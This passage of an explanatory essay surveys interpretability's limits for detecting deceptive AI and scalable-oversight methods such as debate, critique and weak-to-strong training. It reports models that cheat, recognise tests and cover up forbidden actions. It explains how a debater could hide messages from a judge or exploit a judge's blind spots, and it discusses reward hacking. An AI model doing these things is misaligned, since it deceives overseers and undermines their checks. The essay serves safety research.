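The compute these tools require also limits how much they can cover. Running a natural language autoencoder on every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and many of the agents' transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions. If the activations reveal a plan to cheat at only 20 tokens in a one-million-token transcript, an auditor who examines 10,000 tokens at random has about an 18% chance of including any of them. Probes take little enough compute to run on every token, but they can detect only the faults that someone has thought to train them for.

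### Why finding nothing proves little

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda, who runs DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, responded to Amodei's essay. He once believed interpretability was the only realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable. He now thinks people who argue this are right about the flaws of relying on a model's outputs, but don't hold interpretability to the same standard.

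The tools miss things, and researchers rarely have a known right answer to measure them against. Models also seem to contain many odd rules and half-learned habits alongside the parts that are easier to understand. Nanda guesses that important abilities such as deception are in the easier parts, but isn't sure. A sufficiently capable model might even learn to arrange its activations so that the tools can't read them. So interpretability might detect deception, but he doesn't see how it could rule it out.

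A hypothetical example shows how hard that is. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden motive, and an audit detects it 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After one clean audit, the chance that the model has a hidden motive falls from 10% to 8.6%. After 20 clean audits, it falls to 0.4% if the audits are independent.

If the tool can never detect half of the possible hidden motives and finds the others in 15% of audits, the chance that the model has a hidden motive is about 5.5% after 20 clean audits. No number of further audits can bring it below 5.3%. Auditing games can measure how often a tool finds faults that people plant, but not how many other kinds of fault exist.

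A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Another commenter replied that, as far as he knew, no explanation had yet accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. Nanda worried that a rebuilt model might still carry over things that people hadn't really understood. He was also unsure what might emerge from a very large number of small rules, even if each made sense individually.

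Nanda still wants to use interpretability, as one layer of defence among several. Each layer is useful if it catches things the others miss. Suppose a monitor reading a model's written reasoning misses 20% of attempts at sabotage, and a probe on the model's activations misses 40%. If their failures are unrelated, only 8% of attempts get past both. But if the probe misses everything the monitor misses, 20% still get past both, so adding the probe doesn't help.

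By "high reliability", Nanda means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Even if each layer of safeguards missed only 20% of the time, reaching that level would take five layers whose failures were completely unrelated. A very capable model might try to evade all five at once, which would make their failures related. Nanda doesn't expect any current line of research to provide that level of safety for superintelligent systems. He is more hopeful about using imperfect tools on the powerful but less capable systems that will come first, and admits he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

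In July 2025 he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should help people "muddle through", if other techniques fill the gaps. If this means catching any one concept about 81% of the time, it could work quite well against a long plan to deceive someone, which would probably involve many suspicious concepts, but it would work less well against a backdoor whose only sign was a single unusual feature.

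One commenter doubts that evidence from activations would convince other people that a model was deceptive, even when interpretability tools work. A company's executives might understandably hesitate to withdraw a profitable product when the evidence of a bad motive comes from a tool known to produce made-up details. The commenter prefers research on control, which aims to stop a model from doing serious harm even if it tries to. Much of that research doesn't require knowing whether the model is deceptive.

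### Why two laboratories changed their plans

By December 2025, DeepMind's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose a problem that matters for safety and a measurable task to represent it. They try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, reading its reasoning or training a probe, and develop more complicated ones only if those fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda used the Sonnet 4.5 audit as an example of useful work that required very little understanding of the model.

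The team gave two main reasons. First, models had started to show behaviour worth investigating, such as cheating and recognising tests, so researchers no longer had to rely on toy problems. Second, attempts at complete explanations had made disappointing progress, at DeepMind and elsewhere. For example, descriptions from sparse autoencoders still contain large errors, and it is hard to learn what a component does by switching it off, because other parts of the network may compensate.

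A measurable task can also mislead researchers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". It could score very well on a test full of such lies and still miss careful deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task but fail at the real goal.

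Anthropic announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Its interpretability team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable components. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic science, including studying how models think and how they generalise from their training.

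Anthropic's reasons have more to do with urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported a similar loss of monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. If people can learn less from what models write, they need better ways to monitor activations. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time, and Lindsey reports that his team has put significant effort into finding out.

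*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the pragmatic approach gives up too much, because requiring researchers to beat simple methods on a measurable task will favour methods that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. In this view, natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the verbaliser can invent the thoughts that people are trying to monitor.

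The first criticism is correct, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept it. The second describes a real danger, but "fail" is too harsh for a tool that helped to find the faulty translations and won an auditing game several times as often as the alternatives. The broader worry about understanding is more persuasive. A developer can steer a model away from evaluation awareness without knowing how the model recognises tests, but then has little basis for predicting whether the same method will work on the next model.

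A commenter on the DeepMind post objects to planning research around its expected usefulness at all, because people can rarely say in advance how a major breakthrough will help. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories, and Darwin spent about twenty years on his before publishing it. DeepMind's approach allows for research driven by curiosity, but the team suggests setting a time limit and then looking for a task that tests the idea. The team itself aims for two weeks, though it accepts that the best length will vary.

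DeepMind's team describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and doesn't ask everyone to stop ambitious work. Goodfire and the Alignment Research Center are working on much fuller explanations of networks, which, if they succeed, might come closer to Amodei's brain scan than probes and steering vectors could. But in the best published test without training data, the tools missed a planted motive at least 85% of the time, so they would have to improve greatly for Anthropic to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

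## How can a weaker judge check a stronger system?

Most methods of scalable oversight rely on a judge, either a person or a weaker model that people have more reason to trust, and don't use the network's activations. They work only if checking an answer is easier than producing it, which is often the case. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve but a minute to check, and a beginner at Go can count the score after a game between two programs that play better than any human.

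### Where checking gets hard

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what people can do. People can label a photograph themselves. They may be unable to steer a robot through a backflip, but they can recognise a good one. Other questions are harder because their answers can have flaws that nobody would notice unaided. Another AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be wrong, so the criticism may need criticising too.

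Sometimes checking an answer is no easier than producing it. For example, people can't check a 30-year pension forecast by waiting for the result. Checking can be much harder than producing if the producer wants to hide something. Goldwasser and colleagues described cryptographic backdoors that an attacker can plant in a model but no efficient test can find.

### One wrong row in a million

A company wants to know how much of last year's spending it can deduct from its taxes. Its ledger has 1,048,576 rows, each with a scanned receipt, and a person needs about a minute to decide how much of a receipt is deductible. Checking every row would take 8.7 work-years.

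An AI system, the bookkeeper, reads all the receipts and reports a total of $40,000,900. The correct total is $40,000,000, because the bookkeeper has counted a $900 holiday flight as a business trip. A second AI system, the challenger, has also read the receipts and disputes the total. A human judge can settle the dispute like this:

1. The bookkeeper states a subtotal for each half of the ledger, $19,500,000 for the first and $20,500,900 for the second.
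2. The judge checks that the subtotals add up to the total.
3. The challenger names the half whose subtotal is wrong, in this case the second.
4. The bookkeeper splits that half in two, and they repeat the process until one row is left.
5. The judge looks at that row's receipt. If the bookkeeper's amount is wrong, the challenger wins.

Halving 1,048,576 rows 20 times leaves one row, so the judge does 20 additions and reads one receipt. If the total is wrong, the bookkeeper can choose which half to put the false amount in, but at least one subtotal must be wrong. If the total is right, the bookkeeper can give correct subtotals every time, and a challenger that objects anyway ends up at a correct row and loses.

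The judge does have to see the real receipt. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin.

This judge lacked only the time to check the whole ledger. Now suppose the receipts are in Japanese, which the judge can't read, and the deductions depend on Japanese tax law. Another eight years with the receipts wouldn't help much. The debaters would have to keep arguing after they reached a single row, first about a translation and then about the wording of a rule, until they got to a question the judge could decide.

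Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof in a field of mathematics that the judge has never studied. If both debaters accept that two objects are each unique, the judge may be able to see that a third must also be unique, without knowing what any of them is. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and readers have reason to be, because people may be bad at checking logic when they don't understand the words, and a debater could exploit that.

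### Debate

The dispute over the ledger is a special case of **debate**, which Irving and colleagues proposed as a way to train AI systems. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

In one of the paper's examples, the debate is about where to go on holiday, a much less tidy subject than a ledger. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. A full comparison would branch into a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only one path through it, with each side choosing the points it expects to win on. If both sides argue as well as possible, the result of that path is evidence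 about the whole tree.

Both debaters can give the same answer, so unlike a lawyer with a guilty client, neither has to defend something false. A debater can win by refuting just one of its opponent's points. Human judges may find that rule unnatural, especially if the opponent's other points are moving.

A person still has to write the instructions for judging and decide the last disputed point. Judging millions of training debates could be a lot of work, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict the human judge's verdicts and using its predictions in most debates. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

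The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only evidence can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

### Three alternatives to debate

In **critique**, one model produces an answer and another model, or a second copy of the same one, lists its flaws. For the ledger, the critic might report that row 640,112 is a holiday flight, and the human judge could confirm this by opening the receipt. Unlike in debate, the first model doesn't reply, so the judge has to decide whether each criticism is correct and how much it matters without hearing the other side. If the critic reports no flaws, the judge can't tell whether it found none or withheld what it found.

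**Recursive reward modelling**, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, strengthens the judge in stages. Developers first train simple assistants whose work people can judge directly, such as one that translates receipts and one that finds duplicates. A person uses these assistants to evaluate a harder job, such as the accounts of a whole department. Developers use those evaluations to train a reward model, which they then use to train a system that does department accounts well. That system then helps people evaluate the accounts of a whole company.

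People remain responsible for the evaluation at every stage, but they rely more and more on assistants from earlier stages, so an early mistake can spread. If each of five stages had an independent 2% chance of introducing a serious undetected mistake, the chance of at least one would be almost 10%.

In **weak-to-strong generalisation**, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, a weak supervisor labels training examples, making some mistakes, and developers train the strong model on those labels. Nobody checks the strong model's answers. The developers hope it will learn what the supervisor meant instead of copying the mistakes. For example, a junior clerk might label 10,000 receipts for tax and get 10% of them wrong. The strong model's pre-training probably included a lot of text about tax, so the labels may only need to show it which question to answer.

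Developers can measure success by how much of the gap between the weak supervisor and a well-trained strong model they recover:

recovered share = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor).

If the clerk is right 90% of the time, the model trained on the clerk's labels 94%, and one trained on correct labels 98%, the recovered share is 4 of the 8 percentage points, or 50%. This calculation needs correct labels, which nobody has for the tasks that matter most. The type of mistake also matters. The model can't easily learn to predict random errors, but if the clerk always accepts hotel bills from conferences, the model can learn that rule as easily as the real one.

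### What debate could decide in theory

Theorists study debate by replacing the human judge with a fast program that never makes mistakes. Alone, the program can solve only problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If an AI system supplies a solution to check, the program can also handle problems in NP, such as large sudokus. Adding a second AI system that attacks the solution lets the program judge even harder problems, and each further reply extends the range again.

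With the number of replies allowed to grow with the size of the question q, the defender wins if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

The defender can force a win if it has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the challenger replies (x₁), the defender has an answer (x₂), and so on, until the judge H accepts. Deciding whether a player can force a win in such a game is a standard problem in **PSPACE**, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Every other problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a game of this kind, so Irving and colleagues conclude that debate with optimal play can decide every problem in PSPACE.

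The halving trick shows more concretely how a weak judge can check a long computation. Suppose a program uses little memory but runs for about a trillion steps. The defender states what is in the memory at the halfway point, the challenger says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on that half. After about 40 halvings, only one step is left for the judge to check. A program that ran for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps would need only 1,000 halvings.

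But honest debaters would need to know what that second program does, and no computer could run it. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy. It suggests that the judge need not be what limits debate, but it doesn't show what real AI systems can do.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) makes this more realistic with **doubly efficient debate**, in which the honest side needs to do only slightly more work than the task itself takes, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements the judge needs doesn't grow with the length of the task. In the simplest version, the bookkeeper writes out its amount for every row and all of its additions, the challenger points directly to a mistake, and the judge checks only that place.

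The paper also covers cases where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In its example, an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear flaws. It leaves one out and estimates that 75% of people would call that study flawed. If the challenger disputes the estimate, the judge asks a sample of people and checks whether the share who call the study flawed is close to 75%.

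The number of human judgements needed grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to changes in the individual judgements. If every judgement becomes up to one percentage point more or less likely, the probability of the final answer changes by up to K points. A "constant" number of judgements can still be enormous, and the published protocol requires about 20 million for one dispute when K is 1. A more careful proof could probably reduce that a lot.

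A bigger limitation is that the defender has to write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. The theorems therefore help a judge who lacks time more than one who could never follow the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may exist but be far too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

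### How little the judge has to read

The amount of reading can be tiny. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits (zeros or ones) of the input and the debate transcript a judge has to look at. They treat the calculation in dispute as a circuit, a network of simple steps called gates, each of which combines two bits into one. If the circuit has s gates, the judge needs at most

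log₂(s) + 3

bits. The defender writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger writes the number of a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂(s) bits, then the gate's output and its two inputs, which are three more. For a calculation with a billion gates, that makes 33 bits.

The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads 19 bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, can reach at most about 524,000 different places across all possible values of those bits. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, some of the input could then never affect the verdict, so the judge needs to read at least 20 bits. More generally, the paper proves that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits needed grows only with the logarithm of the input's size.

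These bounds measure only how much the judge must read, and leave out the time needed to evaluate it. In the ledger, naming a row takes 20 bits, but judging the receipt takes a minute, and a disputed point of tax law might take a week. The proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the challenger can always find the wrong gate.

### When nobody can find the mistake

The ledger example gets harder if the receipts are missing. Checking a row then takes a day, for an AI system as well as for a person, because somebody has to contact the supplier. The judge has time for one check, and the debaters don't have time for a million. The challenger can tell from long experience with other companies' accounts that the total is about $900 too high. The bookkeeper can tell too, but neither knows which row is wrong, and the challenger can't turn its experience into an argument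 that the judge could check.

Both systems can tell that the total is false, but the bookkeeper defends it anyway and splits the ledger in half. The challenger can't tell which half contains the error, so it has to guess, and it has to guess right at each of 20 successive splits. Its chance of leading the judge to the row with the error is one in 1,048,576, so the bookkeeper almost always wins.

The judge can't fix this by believing every challenger who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could say the same about a correct ledger.

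In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe the **obfuscated arguments problem**, which they found when they tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and the researchers had no fix.

The product of two very large primes provides a cleaner example. A fast test will show that this number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and say that no range contains an actual factor. Its opponent can tell that this is false but can't identify which range contains a factor.

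Doubly efficient debate avoids the problem only by requiring an argument short enough for the honest challenger to check every step. In the harder ledger, checking every step would take the challenger a million days.

### Betting on where the mistake is

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn the challenger into an estimator, which no longer has to find the mistake. In **prover-estimator debate**, the bookkeeper, now called the prover, still splits its claim into parts. The estimator says how likely each part is to be right, and the prover has to say which of these probabilities is too high or too low. The prover gains if it is right about that and loses if it is wrong.

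For the harder ledger, the estimator knows that one row is wrong but not which one, so it can give these probabilities:

| Rows in each part | Probability that the part is right |
|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 0% |
| 524,288 | 50% |
| 262,144 | 75% |
| 131,072 | 87.5% |
| 1 | 99.9999% |

The prover might choose a row and say that 99.9999% is too low. If the row is right, the prover gains about a millionth of a point. About once in a million debates the row will be wrong and the prover will lose nearly a whole point, so on average it gains nothing. To do better, it would have to know more than the estimator about where the mistake is. It doesn't, so not knowing where the mistake is now hurts the side defending a falsehood.

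The difficulty comes when the total is correct. A dishonest estimator could give exactly the same probabilities, spreading a false doubt across the rows so that no single estimate is off by more than a millionth. An honest prover would gain only that millionth, so its reward would be so close to a dishonest prover's that training would need around a million debates to detect the difference.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume **stability**, which means that if each part of an argument has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ. When the ledger splits in two, a mistake in either half makes the total wrong, so ρ is 2. The factor of 2 applies at every split, so after 20 splits it has grown to 2²⁰.

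Other claims are much more stable. Suppose the company only wants to know whether most of its receipts are genuine, and the bookkeeper says two-thirds are. For "most" to be false, the bookkeeper must have wrongly labelled at least a sixth of all the receipts as genuine. That is a quarter of the ones it called genuine, so ρ is 4, however many receipts there are. Scientific conclusions that rest on many separate studies can be stable in the same way. Mathematical proofs usually aren't stable, since one false step can ruin them, but a program such as Lean can check them.

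An honest estimator can still avoid losing to a dishonest prover when an argument is unstable. However, the method also rejects true claims if the prover has only unstable arguments for them. Rejecting true claims is safer than accepting false ones, but it could make the method useless for tasks where one hidden mistake is enough to cause a disaster, such as writing code for a power station.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error. The corrected guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

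### A limit on what debate can do

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the estimator's probabilities with a simpler method. The defender splits its claim into parts and says which are true. If the challenger can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to small mistakes, the defender loses immediately. Otherwise, the challenger picks a part at random, with probabilities it calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there, so the challenger never has to know which part is false.

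If the defender's claim is false and the argument has d levels, one run has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching the lie. For example, a three-level argument in which each claim above the bottom is true if most of 99 others are true has 99³, or about 970,000, claims at the bottom, nearly as many as the ledger has rows. If the defender calls two-thirds of each group of 99 true, ρ is about 4, so each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and 300 runs have a 99% chance.

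This guarantee holds for every individual question. Honesty is also the best strategy whatever the other side does, which should make training easier. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. For the harder ledger, ignoring errors that cancel out, a judge and an honest challenger would together have to check about 944,000 rows to be right 95% of the time. The proof assumes that the only way to learn what a person would decide about a row is to ask them. A challenger that could work out where people would find a mistake without going through the rows might make fewer checks sufficient, but nobody has a protocol that guarantees this.

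The same obstacle appears when there is no opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable systems, at least one of them truthful. They design protocols in which a single untrusted system convinces the judge. In one type, the judge checks only a random sample of the human judgements, which works if changing a small fraction of them would not change the answer. If the answer would stay the same with 1% of them wrong, a few hundred checks may be enough, but the judge has to check every judgement if the answer depends on all of them.

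### Correct verdicts with a hidden aim

A debater might also have a goal besides winning. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that there are usually several ways to win honestly. If the ledger contains 50 wrong rows, the challenger can win with any of them. It could choose one from the same department every time, so that every verdict was correct but the judge eventually stopped trusting that department's manager.

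In doubly efficient debate, the defender reports a probability at each step, and it can send the judge a hidden message by nudging these reports slightly up or down. Small enough nudges barely affect its chance of winning, but the information they carry grows with the number of steps, so a long enough debate can convey the whole message.

As a partial defence, the challenger can also object to the average error over many recent steps. Random errors mostly cancel out in an average, so averaging 100 steps reveals nudges about ten times smaller than checking one step does. This defence gives the judge more to check and works only against this particular way of sending a message. None of this undermines the earlier theorems, which are about whether verdicts are correct, but it does mean that people who use debate to learn about a subject, and not just to settle a question, need to worry about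 what the debaters leave out.

### From theorems to training

The theorems apply to debaters that play optimally or nearly so, and training has to produce such debaters. Training by self-play, in which a system competes against copies of itself, has worked extremely well for Go and chess. But Irving and colleagues know of no theory that guarantees it will work for debate, and they describe how training could cycle. Both debaters could learn to be honest and then, with no lies to expose, forget how to expose them. One could then start lying again and win for a while.

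The proof for prover-estimator debate shows that a good strategy for the estimator exists and needs only moderately more computing power than the prover's. However, the procedure that constructs this strategy needs the correct answers, so nobody could run it. Training would have to find something similar by trial and error. Li and colleagues have an advantage here because they give the challenger explicit instructions.

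The debaters also have to be about equally capable, because a much stronger bookkeeper could tell lies that the challenger can't refute. Developers can use the same model for both sides, but then both probably have the same blind spots. If the bookkeeper honestly misreads a receipt, the challenger may misread it the same way and never object. Proofs alone can't settle questions like these, so *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) combines the theory with experimental evidence.

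Mistakes that judges share are much worse than independent ones, because a majority vote may not correct them. If five judges each make independent random errors on 10% of receipts, their majority vote is wrong less than 1% of the time. But people tend to accept a bad argument when they already believe its conclusion, so five judges with the same belief can all make the same mistake.

Debate makes such shared mistakes more dangerous because the debaters decide what the judge sees. A judge might be right about 99.9% of receipts, with all its errors on hotel bills from conferences. This judge would do very well on a random sample. But the ledger has about 1,000 of those bills, and a bookkeeper that had discovered the weakness could put all its false amounts there. The challenger would correctly lead the judge to a false row, and the judge would approve it. A judge's accuracy on random questions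 is therefore a poor predictor of how well debate will work.

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about some fixed set of questions. Their work on prover-estimator debate still lists systematic human error as a problem for future protocols. Irving and colleagues suggest that knowing which questions people judge badly may be enough. The company could then take conference hotels out of the debate and pay a tax adviser to go through all 1,000 bills, which would take about 17 hours.

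## Do debate and critique work when tested?

In many experiments, a judge who hears criticism of an AI system's answer does better than one who hears only a defence of it. The improvement is usually moderate, and it can disappear with a different judge or kind of question.

Many of these experiments offer the judge two answers, one of them right, so a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time. Researchers usually compare debate with **consultancy**, in which one AI system argues for one answer and nobody argues back. They typically make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it is also right 50% of the time. In **open consultancy**, the consultant defends the answer it thinks is right, as a real assistant would. If it is right 75% of the time, so is a judge who always believes it, which makes open consultancy much harder for debate to beat.

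Until 2024, most experiments used questions about a long story that the debaters had read and the judge had not. Very short debates did not improve judges' accuracy, but Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that longer debates between language models raised human judges' accuracy to 88%, from 60% with no help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training debaters to win made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, while training consultants to persuade did not improve accuracy. The benefit of debate mostly disappeared when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with letting a weaker model answer by itself, and found no consistent advantage for debate when no information was hidden.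 So part of the earlier gain probably came from debaters quoting the right passage of the story. This helps judges who can't see the text, but people overseeing an AI system can often see the relevant material and still not understand it.

### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from AI models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from each pair, in three turns of up to 100 words. A participant chose a statement, read the debate and chose again.

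About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. In the 1970s, for example, American policy restricted an existing market for supersonic airliners, but someone who thinks these airliners never existed will probably also believe that the policy only funded exploratory research.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. In the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

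The debate result is encouraging but weaker than it first looks. People started below 50%, so more than half of the 16-point improvement only brought them up to the level of guessing. The percentages match 38 correct answers from 92 people before the debate and 53 after. With a sample that small, the true accuracy after a debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%, and the nine-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also be chance. The experiment does show that more people moved towards the truth than away from it, which isn't guaranteed when both sides are equally good at arguing.

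Some people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, so the benefit may carry over, but this result was not statistically significant.

Confident judges were right more often. People who judged debates, alone or in groups, were right 61.3% of the time overall. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the judges. A developer could train a model on the confident verdicts and discard the rest, provided the confident judges don't all make the same mistakes.

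Combining several people's verdicts also helped. After a debate, simple majority votes were right 62.5% of the time. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised this to 65.3%, the highest figure for human judges in the study. Under this system, if two people choose A with confidence 40 each and one chooses B with confidence 90, B wins by 90 to 80. Most of the benefit of voting is to be expected, because three judges who are each right 57.6% of the time and make independent mistakes will have a correct majority 61.3% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not help, as their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

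### AI models as judges

Since AI models would have to judge most training debates, Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to models weaker than Claude Opus 4.5:

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
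| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People improved more than the models, but five of the six models were still right far more often than people after the debate. The models' training data probably covered these topics, so the debate added little information. The debate seems to have led Gemma, a very small model, to drop correct answers.

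To imitate judges with false beliefs, the researchers also told models what to believe. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy with a false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These numbers are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model to answer from its assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that held on to a false belief may only have been playing its part. Rahman and colleagues used a similar method in an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, in which AI judges with assigned personas did better than people.

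Discussion among AI judges sometimes made their verdicts less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, discussion reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, a judge who was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who was alone in holding the wrong answer. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. Those judges also had different personas, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or the mix of personas helped.

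These were all fairly simple factual questions, and no outside experts checked the statements. An overseer's job is usually harder than picking the true statement out of two.

### When a critic helps

A more realistic task is to accept or reject finished work. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. A strong model writes a solution and an argument for it. The same model, acting as a critic, then writes whether it agrees and why. A weaker model reads everything and judges whether the solution is right.

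The comparison is open consultancy, which has the same solution and defence but no critic. The judge can see the whole problem in both versions, so the critic can't help just by revealing a hidden passage.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
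| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (could be chance) |

The range for the third pair comes from two versions of the judge's instructions. With the simpler version, consultancy worked better and debate gained less.

The points in the last column measure macro-F1, not accuracy. For each kind of solution, right or wrong, the F1 score is

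2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge*, an online post about the work, objected that this measure can improve without any better judgment. Take 100 right solutions and 100 wrong ones. A judge who accepts 90% of them at random gets F1 scores of 0.64 and 0.17, for an average of 0.40. A judge who accepts half at random gets 0.50 on both. The second judge appears to be about ten points better, but both are just guessing.

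The objection is correct about the measure but doesn't explain the results. In the three successful pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. If they had only become stricter, they would have rejected more right solutions too.

Two conditions separated the successful pairs from the others. First, the critic had to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was without a critic. Being much better at solving the problems didn't guarantee this. Second, the judge had to check what the critic said rather than just summarise it. In a review of correct verdicts, the successful judges had done their own checking in at least 91% of the debates. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of cases under consultancy but only 31% with a critic. It seems to have relied on the criticism instead of checking,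 much as the developers in an earlier section relied on a passing test.

Neither condition was met in either unsuccessful pair, so the experiment can't establish which one matters more, and five pairs is a small sample. Still, the conditions are practical because a company can measure them on its own models before it relies on a critic. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports that the three successful pairs also cover mathematics and that judges need a minimum level of ability to benefit.

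Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later exchanges, the judges in the successful pairs reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. A second consultant didn't have the same effect as a critic, at least on code. So one independent criticism may be enough, and it takes fewer resources than a debate.

However, the critic in these experiments was free to agree, and nobody rewarded it for winning. The researchers accept that this isn't adversarial debate. Their results are good evidence that criticism from a capable and reasonably honest model helps a weaker judge, but the experiments didn't test debate's central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because no model had a reason to lie.

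### Training models to win

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and training is a harder test of the judge. If a judge accepts certain bad answers, a model in training will probably learn to give them, because it makes many attempts and training reinforces whatever succeeds. This is an example of **reward hacking**, which means getting a high reward by exploiting mistakes in how the reward is given.

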